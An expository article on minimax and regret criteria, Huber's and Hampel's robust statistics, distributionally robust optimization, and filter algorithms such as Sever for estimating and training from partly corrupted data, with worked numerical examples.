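# Minimax, robust statistics and distributionally robust optimization in machine learning

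## Worst-case, average-case and regret criteria

Minimax methods choose the option whose worst-case loss is smallest. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use them when average loss seems a poor guide, for instance because someone may have tampered with the data or a model will be used in conditions unlike those in its training set. Three research traditions developed from this idea. Robust statistics, which Peter Huber began to develop in the 1960s, studies estimates that stay accurate when a share of the data is wrong. Adversarial online learning studies successive predictions where an opponent may choose every case. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) fits a model to perform tolerably under every probability distribution in some set, instead of under a single one.

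Machine learning developers usually look for the model with the lowest average loss on the examples they have, and they mostly compare finished models by average scores. Worst-case approaches are decades old and address failures that an average can hide, which raises the question of how much they have influenced the most capable models in use.

### The decision problem

These criteria share a vocabulary from statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald put in a general form in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). His framework has an unknown state of the world (in his case, the probability distribution that generates the observations), a set of possible actions, and a loss for each pairing of a state with an action. The statistician may look at data before acting, so she chooses a rule that turns data into an action. The risk of a rule in a given state is its expected loss in that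 state. Wald also counted the cost of collecting the observations.

One of his examples is a factory lot of N units, of which an unknown proportion p are defective. The inspector wants to accept the lot if p is below some threshold and reject it otherwise, but checking every unit costs too much, so he decides from a sample. A lenient rule has low risk when p is small and high risk when p is large, and a strict rule has the opposite pattern. Because the inspector does not know p, he needs a way to reduce each rule's risk curve to a single number.

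A Bayesian assigns probabilities to the states, called a prior, and picks the rule with the lowest average risk under that prior. Wald thought that in many problems nobody could postulate a prior, and that where one did exist, the experimenter usually would not know it. For such cases he considered it reasonable to use the minimax criterion, which selects the rule whose highest risk over all the states is lowest.

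The regret of an action in a state is its loss minus the smallest loss that any available action has in that state, so it excludes the part of the loss that no action could have avoided. The minimax regret criterion chooses the action whose largest regret across states is smallest. It comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) called the quantity "loss" and rejected "regret" as too emotional a word, but "regret" remained in use.

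### A worked example

Suppose there are two states and three actions, with losses of 0 and 10 for A, 8 and 8 for B, and 3 and 9 for C. The last row of the table is for a coin flip between A and C.

| Action | Loss in state 1 | Loss in state 2 | Largest loss | Average loss if state 2 has probability 0.8 | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 | 8.0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
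| B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 9 | 7.8 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Half A, half C | 1.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 7.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The largest losses of actions A, B and C are 10, 8 and 9, so the minimax choice is B. The regret of an action in a given state is its loss minus the smallest loss possible in that state, which is 0 in state 1 and 8 in state 2. The largest regrets are 2, 8 and 3, so the minimax regret choice is A. A Bayesian who gives state 2 a probability of 0.8 chooses C, because its expected loss is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.8, while A and B both have an expected loss of 8. She would choose A if she gave state 2 a probability below 0.75, and B if she gave it one above 5/6.

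B wins under minimax because it saves 2 in state 2, and the criterion ignores the extra loss of 8 that B incurs in state 1. Regret counts that extra loss because it subtracts the lowest achievable loss in each state. The subtraction doesn't change the Bayesian ranking, since it lowers the average loss of every action by the same amount (0.8 × 8 = 6.4).

Savage argued for the subtraction with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 unit in either state. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth 10 if it is defective. If the ladder is defective, the smallest possible loss is 1, and only always throwing the ladder away guarantees it. An owner who minimizes the largest raw loss therefore throws the ladder away whatever the test results, which Savage found absurd. Action B in the table corresponds to throwing the ladder away.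 Every action loses at least 8 in state 2, so a minimax decision-maker chooses B after any test result that is possible in state 2, even one that makes state 1 nearly certain.

Wald stated his minimax rule for raw loss. According to Savage, though, Wald regarded problems where each state has some action with zero loss as typical, and in those problems minimax loss and minimax regret coincide. Statisticians still dispute whether either rule is a sensible guide.

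### Mixing and the minimax theorem

Flipping a fair coin to choose between A and C reduces the largest expected regret to 1.5, compared with 2 for the best single action. The expected regret is ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5 in state 1 and ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 in state 2.

No other mixture has a maximum regret below 1.5. If state 1 has probability 0.25 and state 2 has probability 0.75, the average regrets are 1.5 for A, 2 for B and 1.5 for C. Any mixture of the three therefore has an average regret of at least 1.5, and the larger of its regrets in the two states is at least that average.

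The same reasoning works far more generally, by a theorem that von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"), proved for games in which one player's loss is the other's gain. Let *M* be the table of losses, *p* the probabilities with which the decision-maker mixes the rows, and *q* the probabilities with which an opponent mixes the columns. If each side has finitely many options, then

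$$\min_p \max_q \; p^{\top} M q \;=\; \max_q \min_p \; p^{\top} M q .$$

On the left side of the equality, the decision-maker commits to a mixture and the opponent replies, while on the right the opponent commits first. Without mixing, the order matters. In the regret table, the lowest regret a decision-maker can guarantee is 2 when moving first and 0 when told the state first. If both sides can mix, both orders give 1.5. The equality can fail when the players have infinitely many options, as they usually do in statistics, and Wald spent a chapter of his book on conditions under which it holds.

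The opponent's best mixture is the least favourable prior, under which a decision-maker who believes it and responds optimally does worst. For regret in the example, it is the mixture of 0.25 and 0.75 from the proof. For raw loss, any prior that gives state 2 a probability of 5/6 or more is least favourable, and B is a best response to all of them. Wald showed that, under weak conditions, a minimax rule is also a Bayes rule for a least favourable prior, so someone who follows minimax acts like a Bayesian with the most pessimistic beliefs the problem allows.

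Wald introduced risk functions and studied minimax rules in 1939, and by his own account he recognized the connection with game theory in 1945. A University of St Andrews biography of Wald notes disagreement over how much the minimax idea owed to von Neumann; Savage thought it likely that the debt was large. Wald acknowledged a limit to the analogy with a game. He wrote that Nature can hardly be out to maximize anyone's risk, though an experimenter who does not know Nature's choice might reasonably behave as if it were. His caution applies to the factory inspector, who has no opponent, but it has less force when an attacker is writing some of the data.

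### Learning from a sample

In machine learning the state is the distribution *P* of the cases a model will meet, and the action is a choice of the model's parameters *w*. Vladimir Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, a conference paper from the early 1990s, defined the risk of a model that answers f(x, w) to an input x, when the right answer is y, as

$$R(w) = \int L\big(y, f(x,w)\big)\, dP(x,y).$$

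Nobody knows *P*, so the learner substitutes the average loss on *n* training examples,

$$E(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x_i,w)\big),$$

and chooses the *w* that makes it smallest. This is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It rests on the assumption that every example, in training and in later use, comes independently from the same fixed distribution.

Vapnik reported that ERM also requires the gap between the empirical risk E(w) and the expected risk R(w) to shrink as the number of examples grows, and to do so for all available models at once, including the one with the widest gap. His bounds on this gap hold for any distribution *P*, so the theory of average-case learning already includes a worst case. However, the training and test data must come from the same *P*.

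His paper also gives an early example of the practice. A neural network trained by ERM on 9,709 images of digits from the US postal service misread 5.1% of the 2,007 digits in a test set, compared with about 2.5% for people. The 5.1% figure alone does not show whether the errors were spread evenly or fell mostly on a few people's handwriting.

### What the adversary controls

The three worst-case traditions differ in where they drop the assumption that training and test data share a single distribution. In robust statistics, the adversary corrupts a fraction of the training data before the statistician sees them, and the statistician still aims to do well on the clean distribution. In DRO, the training data are uncorrupted. After the learner fixes the model, the adversary picks the test distribution from an ambiguity set, usually the distributions within some distance of the training data.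 *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) bases its comparison of the two fields on this difference in timing.

The online adversary has more freedom than either, since it controls the whole sequence and the data need not come from any distribution. In *Turning Theory into Algorithms*, Jonathan Huggins (2012) describes a game in which the learner and Nature each make a move in every round and then see what the other did. An adversary this strong can make any learner's total loss large, so researchers usually measure sequential regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

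Robust statistics and DRO treat a badly fitting example in opposite ways because they make different assumptions about when the damage to the data occurs. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on each of nine training examples and 11 on a tenth, so its average loss is 2. A robust statistician who suspects that one example in ten is corrupt may discard the tenth, which reduces the average to 1. A DRO adversary who may double the weight of any one example, scaling down the rest, will double the tenth, which raises the loss to 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 1 = 3. Blanchet and colleagues call robust statistics optimistic, because the damage is already done and the statistician can try to undo it, and DRO pessimistic, because the damage is still to come. If the tenth example is a labelling mistake, DRO pushes the model towards fitting it, but if the example represents a rare kind of user, discarding it leaves that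 kind of user out of the training loss.

The terminology of robust statistics and distributionally robust optimization (DRO) makes them easy to confuse. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the phrase "distributional robustness" to Huber, who used it in 1981 for protection against outliers. They also point out that replacing the worst distribution in a DRO problem with the best one recovers many of the estimators of robust statistics. Data contamination and distribution shift can also occur together. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) treats them as a sequence in which the source of the training data is contaminated first and the test distribution then shifts.

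### Frontier models and four kinds of influence

Each stage of developing a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, relies on some kind of average. Developers first pretrain the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and training lowers the average loss over a data mixture, meaning the chosen proportions of web pages, books, code and other sources. In post-training, developers tune the model using example answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, and rewards for results that a program can check, such as a correct sum. They then score it on benchmarks, which are collections of questions or tasks, and the main number they report is usually the share it gets right.

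How far the worst-case traditions have shaped the training and evaluation of these models, and why they have not shaped them further, depends on what counts as influence. Developers can adopt any one of an algorithm, an objective, a guarantee or an evaluation criterion without the others.

Algorithms are the easiest part of this work to adopt because developers can use them without the theory. Blanchet and colleagues list ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, among the methods that are distributionally robust in a precise sense. A developer can use dropout without thinking of an ambiguity set. If mathematicians prove such an equivalence after a method is already in use, it is also poor evidence that worst-case theory contributed to the method's adoption.

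A team that trains a model to minimize its largest risk across twenty languages has adopted a minimax objective, even if it uses a standard optimizer and has no proof that the optimizer reaches the minimum. Theoretical guarantees, by contrast, often cover methods that nobody uses. Huggins reported in 2012 that he often heard theoretical bounds dismissed as "meaningless in practice" or as results about algorithms that no one would run. A worst-case evaluation criterion is a weaker commitment than an objective because it requires no change to training. A laboratory can train only to minimize average risk and still publish its model's accuracy on the language where it does worst.

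## Estimating from data that are partly corrupted

Robust statistics began with the discovery that very little contamination can turn a good method into a poor one. Two common measures of the spread of a set of readings were the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and the mean deviation, which is the average distance from the mean. The astronomer Arthur Eddington favoured the mean deviation. Ronald Fisher objected in 1920 that it is only 88% efficient when the errors follow a normal distribution, meaning that it needs 100 readings to match the precision of the standard deviation with 88.

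In 1960 the Princeton statistician John Tukey reopened the dispute. He supposed that most errors come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and a small fraction ε from a normal distribution with the same mean and three times the standard deviation. The mean deviation becomes more efficient than the standard deviation once ε exceeds 0.0018, about two readings in a thousand, and is about twice as efficient at ε = 0.05. (Tukey's own threshold was 0.018, according to Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*; Peter Huber later corrected it.) The standard deviation is less efficient because its precision depends on the fourth powers of the errors, which are on average 81 times larger for the wide errors than for the ordinary ones. Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, write that the result surprised most statisticians of the time.

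A histogram would not reveal two such readings in a thousand. Tukey reasoned that analysts would notice gross departures from normality, so the danger lay in departures they could barely detect. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, considers this insight Tukey's most decisive contribution to the field. Real data often contain far more errors than two in a thousand. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected reports of 8–12% gross errors in a clinic's medical records and of 5% certain and 2% suspected errors in seismogram readings. He concluded that 5–10% wrong values seemed to be the rule.

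Corrupted data make averages less precise too, though the effect is smaller than for standard deviations. With 10% of Tukey's wide errors, the variance of a single reading rises from 1 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, and the mean becomes no more precise than the median. According to Hampel, a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest 6% of readings stays at least about 95% efficient for every ε from 0 to 0.1.

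### Huber's game against Nature

Tukey had studied one kind of contamination. Huber's 1964 paper, *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (reprinted in 1992), set up a model that allows many kinds:

$$F = (1-\varepsilon)\,G + \varepsilon H .$$

The statistician wants to estimate θ, the unknown centre of the distribution of good readings, *G*, which here is normal with standard deviation 1. She knows nothing or almost nothing about *H*, the distribution of bad readings. Hampel (1992) calls Huber (1964) the founding paper of robust statistics because it first defined in general mathematical terms what it means for a model to be approximately valid.

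Huber looked for the answer among M-estimators, which generalize maximum likelihood. An M-estimator chooses the value *t* that minimizes the sum of ρ(xᵢ − t) over the readings, for some loss function ρ. Where ρ has a derivative ψ, this usually amounts to solving

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi(x_i - t) = 0 .$$

The squared loss ρ(u) = u²/2 has ψ(u) = u and yields the mean. The absolute loss ρ(u) = |u| has ψ(u) equal to the sign of u and yields the median. Huber's loss is quadratic near zero and linear further out:

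$$\rho_k(u) = \begin{cases} u^2/2, & |u| \le k,\\ k|u| - k^2/2, & |u| > k,\end{cases} \qquad \psi_k(u) = \min\{k, \max(-k, u)\}.$$

The function ψ measures how strongly each reading influences the estimate. Under squared loss, this influence grows without limit as the reading gets farther from the estimate, while Huber's version clips it at *k*. Neural network training also uses other forms of clipping.

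The statistician in Huber's game chooses ψ, and Nature chooses *H*. The payoff to Nature is the estimator's asymptotic variance, meaning *n* times its variance in large samples of size *n*. For symmetric distributions and well-behaved ψ it equals

$$V(\psi, F) = \frac{E_F[\psi^2]}{\left(E_F[\psi']\right)^2},$$

with the readings measured from the true centre. Von Neumann's minimax theorem does not cover this game, because both players have infinitely many options. Huber instead constructed a solution. He found a ψ₀ and a distribution F₀, which Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, a set of lecture slides, presents as a saddle point:

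$$\max_F V(\psi_0, F) = V(\psi_0, F_0) = \min_\psi V(\psi, F_0).$$

Neither player can gain by changing their choice alone. The distribution F₀ is least favourable, in the same sense as the least favourable priors of decision theory. Its density, centred at zero, is a scaled-down normal curve in the middle with exponential tails:

$$f_0(x) = \begin{cases} (1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(x), & |x| \le k,\\ (1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(k)\,e^{-k(|x|-k)}, & |x| > k,\end{cases}$$

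where φ is the standard normal density. The statistician's answer is the clipped function ψₖ.

To see why, suppose first that Nature has committed to F₀. Maximum likelihood is the most precise method in large samples, and its ψ is −f₀′/f₀, which equals *x* in the normal centre and ±*k* in the exponential tails. This is ψₖ. Now suppose that the statistician has committed to ψₖ. A bad reading does most damage beyond ±*k*, where ψ² reaches its maximum, k², and ψ′ is zero, because this maximizes the numerator of the variance and minimizes the denominator. F₀ already puts all its contamination there, so Nature has no better reply.

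A bad reading just beyond *k* adds as much to this variance as one a thousand times further out, so the worst-case contamination doesn't need extreme values and can look like a slightly heavy tail. This is close to the situation that worried Tukey.

### Five per cent contamination

The threshold *k* follows from ε, because the area under f₀ must be 1. If Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, this condition is

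$$\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon} = 2\Phi(k) - 1 + \frac{2\varphi(k)}{k}.$$

For ε = 0.05, the left side is 1.0526. At *k* = 1.4, the right side is 0.8385 + 0.2139 = 1.0524, so *k* is about 1.4. For ε = 0.01, *k* is about 1.95, and for ε = 0.1 it is about 1.14. As ε shrinks to zero, *k* grows without limit and the estimator approaches the mean. As ε approaches 1, the estimator approaches the median.

The worst-case variance is 1/[(1 − ε)(2Φ(k) − 1)], which is 1/(0.95 × 0.838), or about 1.26. The statistician therefore needs at most 26% more readings than she would need with clean data and the mean. The mean itself has variance (1 − ε) + εE_H[x²], and Nature can make this as large as it likes by spreading out *H*. The formulas give these asymptotic variances:

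| Estimator | Clean normal data | 5% of Tukey's wide errors | Worst symmetric 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.40 | unbounded |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Huber, k = 1.4 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.26 |

The median also has a finite worst case, but it is much less precise than the mean on clean data. Huber's estimator has about 5% more variance than the mean on such data.

### Influence and breakdown

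Frank Hampel took a different approach in his 1968 doctoral thesis. He asked how much an estimate moves when a tiny amount of contamination appears at a single point. Let *T*(F) be the value that an estimator approaches on unlimited data from *F*, and let Δₓ be the distribution that puts all its probability at *x*. The influence function is

$$IF(x; T, F) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-t)F + t\Delta_x\big) - T(F)}{t}.$$

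The influence of a reading *x* on the sample mean is *x* minus the true mean, so it grows without limit as the reading moves farther away. For an M-estimator, the influence is proportional to ψ. At the standard normal distribution, the influence of a reading is at most 1.25 in size for the median and at most 1.4/0.8385 = 1.67 for the Huber estimator with k = 1.4.

The largest error that contamination can cause, however much data there is, is roughly ε times the largest influence. With ε = 0.05, this gives 0.063 for the median and 0.083 for the Huber estimator, in units of the standard deviation. The exact values are about 0.066 and 0.088. The approximation gets worse as ε grows and eventually fails. For example, once half the readings are bad, they can move the median arbitrarily far, although its influence function is still at most 1.25.

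The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push its estimate arbitrarily far off. A single bad reading can do this to the mean, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n in a sample of *n* readings, which approaches zero as *n* grows. A mean trimmed by 10% at each end has a breakdown point of about 10%. The median and the Huber estimator reach 50% in large samples, provided that the Huber estimator has a reliable measure of the readings' spread. This is the highest breakdown point possible for any estimator whose estimate shifts by the same constant when a constant is added to every reading.

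Huber's minimax variance is defined for a fixed fraction ε of corrupted data, between the infinitesimal fraction that influence describes and the fraction at which an estimator breaks down. The estimator that minimizes it may not be the best by the other two measures. The median has the smallest maximum influence of any M-estimator at the normal distribution and the highest possible breakdown point, but at 5% contamination its worst-case variance is 1.74, compared with 1.26 for the Huber estimator. A high breakdown point guarantees only that the estimate stays finite, which is a weak guarantee when a few per cent of the readings are wrong. Huber thought it as foolish to insist uncritically on a breakdown point close to 50% as to use uncritically a procedure with one below 5%.

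### One bad reading in ten

Hampel illustrated these estimators with a sample that generations of textbook writers had treated as normally distributed. In 1905 Cushny and Peebles published the effects of two sleeping drugs on ten patients. The difference between the drugs, in hours of extra sleep, was 1.3 for two of the patients, and 0.0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 2.4 and 4.6 for the other eight. Their mean is 1.58 and their median is 1.30.

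The Huber estimator needs a measure of spread, because *k* is in units of the standard deviation of the good readings. One robust choice is the median distance from the median, here 0.4, multiplied by 1.483 to match the standard deviation of normal data. That gives 0.593. With k = 1.4 the clipping distance is 1.4 × 0.593 = 0.83 hours. If the estimate *t* lies near 1.4, the readings 0.0, 2.4 and 4.6 are more than 0.83 away from it and the other seven, which add up to 8.8, are closer. The equation for *t* is

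$$(8.8 - 7t) - 0.83 + 0.83 + 0.83 = 0,$$

so t = 9.63/7 = 1.38. The same answer comes from moving 0.0 up to 0.55, moving 2.4 and 4.6 down to 2.21, and averaging all ten.

Now suppose a clerk drops the decimal point in 4.6 and records 46. The mean rises to 5.72 hours, which is larger than nine of the ten readings. The median stays at 1.30 and the Huber estimate at 1.38, because the reading already had the maximum pull at 4.6.

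Even without the clerk's mistake, the mean fell outside the range of the other ten estimates that Hampel computed from the original sample, which all lay between 1.24 and 1.40. His 95% confidence interval for the mean ran from 0.70 to 2.46, roughly twice as long as the interval from 0.87 to 1.79 with 20% trimming at each end. He recommended rounding the robust estimates to about 1.3, and did not claim that the sample could distinguish between the robust estimators.

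### Where the guarantee stops

The variance result assumes that the contamination is symmetric around the true centre. Contamination from an attacker, or from an instrument that sticks at its highest setting, need not be symmetric. If all the bad readings lie far to one side, the mean, the median and the Huber estimator all acquire a bias that more data will not remove. Huber showed that the median has the smallest worst-case bias among estimators that shift by the same amount as the data. At ε = 0.05 this bias is the 0.066 standard deviations given above, about as large as the median's standard error in a sample of 400. In larger samples the bias exceeds the standard error, and reducing the variance matters less and less. The problem becomes much more serious when an estimate has thousands of coordinates.

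The standard deviation of the good readings is also rarely known. Estimating it with the ordinary standard deviation of all the readings makes the Huber estimate less robust, because outliers inflate the standard deviation and therefore the clipping distance. In the sleep data with the misplaced decimal point, the ordinary standard deviation is 14.2, the clipping distance becomes 19.8, and the Huber estimate rises from 1.38 to 3.45. Cleaning the data first can fail for a similar reason. Several outliers can inflate the measure of spread so much that none of them looks unusual, which Loh calls masking.

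Preparing for more contamination increases the estimator's variance on clean data. Choosing k = 1.14, which protects against 10% contamination, raises the variance on clean normal data by about 8%, compared with 5% for k = 1.4. Huber reports that Tukey thought such differences unimportant to users, for whom all efficiencies between 90% and 100% are nearly the same.

In other problems, the extreme readings are part of the quantity of interest. Hampel's example was average income. The largest incomes are real, and an estimator that limits their influence will estimate the average poorly.

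### The Princeton study and Stigler's test

Huber's theorem describes very large samples. To study small ones, Tukey, Huber, Hampel, Peter Bickel, David Andrews and W. H. Rogers ran a large simulation at Princeton in 1970–71 and published it as *Robust Estimates of Location* (1972). They compared the variances of between 64 and about 70 estimators (participants and later writers give different counts) under about 20 error distributions, mostly in samples of 20 but sometimes of 5, 10 or 40. Ordinary simulation was too noisy to tell the better estimators apart, so Tukey devised methods that used information about how the computer had generated each sample.

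Trimmed means and Huber estimators did well. When very distant outliers were possible, though, they were less efficient than M-estimators whose ψ returns to zero, so that readings far enough away have no influence. In one of Hampel's versions, a reading's influence grows with its distance from the estimate until that distance reaches 2.5 times the readings' median distance from their median. The influence then stays constant up to 4.5 times and falls steadily to zero at 9.5 times. A 1972 follow-up tested the older practice of rejecting outliers by a fixed rule and averaging the rest. These rules did about as well as the best estimators when the bad readings lay far from the others, but considerably worse when the distribution just had somewhat more weight in its flanks than a normal one, because good and bad readings were then not clearly separated.

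These rankings depend on which distributions the team studied, and the members disagreed about which to include. Huber wanted Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails than the normal. Tukey thought it was too close to the normal to include. A few months later, a senior statistician told Huber that the same distribution was too long-tailed to be of practical interest. The study also considered only symmetric distributions with long tails, which suited the robust estimators.

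Stigler (1977), in *Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?*, tested eleven estimators on 20 sets of historical measurements of the sun's parallax (1761), the mean density of the earth (1798) and the speed of light (around 1880), and compared each estimate with the modern value. Light trimming improved somewhat on the mean, but the mean compared favourably with many of the newer proposals. This result was sobering for a field whose mood in the 1960s Stigler later described as euphoric in *The Changing History of Robustness* (2010). Huber also considered light trimming in a comment printed with the 1977 paper.

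Stigler's comparison is valuable because it uses real errors rather than simulated ones, but it is a weak test of protection against outliers. An old instrument may shift all its readings in one direction, which shifts every estimate in the comparison too. If the readings are all half a unit too high and two estimates differ by a twentieth of a unit, the lower one scores better, whichever method produced it. With only twenty data sets on three physical constants, such accidents could easily affect the results. Hampel had also suggested in 1973 that the mean survived in practice partly because analysts removed outliers before calculating it. If the original observers did so, the mean in Stigler's test was already partly robust.

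Smith and Iglewicz (1982), in *An Effective Classroom Technique for Comparison of Robust Estimators*, proposed having students repeat Stigler's kind of comparison with simple experiments whose true values are known. Such experiments still involve real measurement errors and allow many more trials than the historical record does.

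## Corrupted data in high dimensions and poisoned training sets

If 1% of normally distributed readings are bad, they can shift the median by at most about 0.013 standard deviations, however extreme they are. When each data point has many coordinates, taking the median of each coordinate separately can produce an error of that size in all of them at once. The squares of these errors add up, so with *d* coordinates the estimate can be about 0.013√d standard deviations from the true mean, which is about 1.3 when d = 10,000. In general, if a fraction ε of the points are bad, the error can be of order ε√d.

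Huber's adversary adds bad readings without seeing the good ones. Recent work on this problem usually assumes a stronger adversary. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses the strong contamination model throughout, in which the adversary inspects all *n* points and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary values. It can also bias the good data by choosing which points to delete. The statistician wants an error that depends on ε and not on the dimension *d*.

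For normal data, no method can guarantee an error below order ε, even against Huber's adversary. If two normal distributions have means about ε apart, the adversary can make them identical by adding contamination to each, and no method can then distinguish them, however much data it has.

### Outliers that look ordinary

Suppose the good points come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1 in each of 10,000 independent coordinates, and the adversary places 1% of the points at or very near (1, 1, …, 1). No single coordinate of a bad point looks suspicious, because 1 is only one standard deviation from the mean. Distance from the mean doesn't distinguish the bad points either, because good and bad points both lie about √10,000 = 100 from it. But together the bad points move the sample mean by 0.01 × 100 = 1. They move the coordinate-wise median by 1.27, so the median does worse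 than the mean here.

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data points, also moves by about 1. Diakonikolas and Kane note that its error can be of order ε√d when all the outliers lie in the same direction.

Tukey had proposed an estimator without this weakness. Projecting the data onto one direction makes the problem one-dimensional, and the ordinary median then solves it with an error of order ε. The Tukey median is a point that fits these projections as well as possible in every direction at once, and for normal data its error stays of order ε however large *d* is. But computing it is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it quickly on all inputs, and the usual approximations get worse as *d* grows. Another method, which checks a grid of directions, has an equally small error, but its running time grows like 2^d. Researchers found similar obstacles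 for essentially all the classical robust estimators. Before 2016, the fast methods therefore had errors that grew with a power of *d*, and the accurate ones took too long to run when *d* was large.

### The filter

Two groups independently found fast algorithms with much smaller errors in 2016. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, relied on the fact that a few bad points cannot move the mean far without inflating the variance in some direction. If a fraction ε of the points moves the mean by δ, those points must lie δ/ε from the mean of the good points, on average, in the direction of the shift. When the good points have variance 1, the variance of the whole set in that direction is at least

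$$(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\left(\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 = (1-\varepsilon)\left(1 + \frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

In the example, δ is 1 and ε is 0.01, so the variance along the diagonal is about 100 instead of 1. The filter algorithm searches for such directions:

1. Remove any points so far from the rest that they are obviously bad.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
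3. Find the direction in which the variance is largest, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
4. If the variance in that direction is close to what good data would produce, stop and return the mean.
5. Otherwise, remove points that lie far from the mean in that direction and go back to step 2.

One rule for step 5 scores each point by its squared distance from the mean along the chosen direction. It then draws a random threshold between zero and the largest score and removes every point that scores at or above it. In the example, a bad point scores 99² = 9,801 and a good point scores 2 on average. Almost no good point scores above 50, so more than 99% of the possible thresholds remove all the bad points and practically none of the good ones. The separation is often less clear. But whenever the variance is high enough for the filter to act, the bad points account for at least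 half of the total score, so each round removes at least as many bad points as good ones on average.

An adversary can also put bad points far out on both sides of the mean, which inflates the variance without moving the mean. The filter then uses a round to remove points that weren't biasing the estimate. To bias the final estimate, the adversary has to keep the shift in the mean small enough that the extra variance looks like natural variation.

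The size of such a shift depends on the good data, which the proofs require to be stable. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* defines stability to mean that removing any fraction ε of the points changes the mean by at most δ and the variance in any direction by at most δ²/ε. For normal data with known covariance, the variance can change by an amount of order ε ln(1/ε). Setting δ²/ε equal to this gives δ = ε√(ln(1/ε)), which is the order of the filter's error. If the good data are only known to have bounded variance, the variance can change by a constant amount, and the error rises to order √ε.

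Diakonikolas and colleagues also gave a slower version that reweights points instead of removing them. It caps each point's weight at slightly more than an equal share and looks for weights that bring the variance close to 1 in every direction.

In *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) discard distant points, then split the space into the half of the directions with the most variance and the half with the least. The remaining bad points can add only a limited total variance, so they cannot inflate it greatly in more than half of the directions, and the plain mean is accurate in the low-variance half. The algorithm repeats the split on the high-variance half until one dimension is left, where it takes the median. For d = 10,000 this takes about 13 splits. Each split adds a squared error of order ε², so the total error is of order ε√(ln d).

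The table compares the rates for normal data with known covariance, except where it states a weaker assumption, and ignores constant factors.

| Method | Order of error | Value at d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01 | Feasible at this size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | ε√d | 1 | yes |
| Lai and colleagues | ε√(ln d) | 0.03 | yes |
| Filter | ε√(ln(1/ε)) | 0.02 | yes |
| Filter, bounded variance only | √ε | 0.1 | yes |
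| Tukey median | ε | 0.01 | no |

These values also hold only with plenty of data. The average of *n* clean points has an error of about √(d/n), so when d = 10,000 it takes roughly 25 million points to bring the sampling error down to 0.02. If the covariance is also unknown, the guarantee for estimating the whole distribution requires on the order of d²/ε² points, which is a trillion in this example. With the filter, the error caused by corruption no longer depends on the dimension, but the amount of data required still grows with *d*.

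The algorithms are practical. Lai and colleagues reported that theirs took a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 points in 500 dimensions. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), by the six researchers who developed the filter, reduced the amount of data needed when the covariance is unknown from order d³ to order d², extended the method to weaker assumptions and tested it on synthetic and real data. Later algorithms run in time nearly proportional to the size of the dataset. Lower bounds that cover a broad class of algorithms suggest that no efficient method can improve on the filter's rate for normal data by more than a constant factor.

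### Sever: filtering gradients

Training a model is more complicated than estimating a mean, but every step depends on a mean, the average gradient of the loss over the training examples. The gradient for one example is a vector of the rates at which its loss changes with each parameter. Training adjusts the parameters until the average gradient is close to zero. Bad examples therefore influence the model through this average, and a filter can look for them among the individual gradients.

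*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm that wraps around an existing training method to handle corrupted data. The algorithm trains the model as usual and computes each example's gradient at the final parameters. It then finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the examples whose gradients lie farthest from the mean in that direction, and trains again. It repeats these steps until a round removes no examples.

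If the good examples' gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, and their average is close enough to the true one, then with probability at least 0.9 Sever finds parameters where the true average gradient has length of order σ√ε, plus any error from the training method itself. The dimension does not appear in this bound. For convex losses, the bound implies that the model's risk is close to the lowest possible. It also holds for neural networks, but there a small gradient does not guarantee a small loss. The proof allows Sever to discard up to 11 times as many examples as the adversary corrupted.

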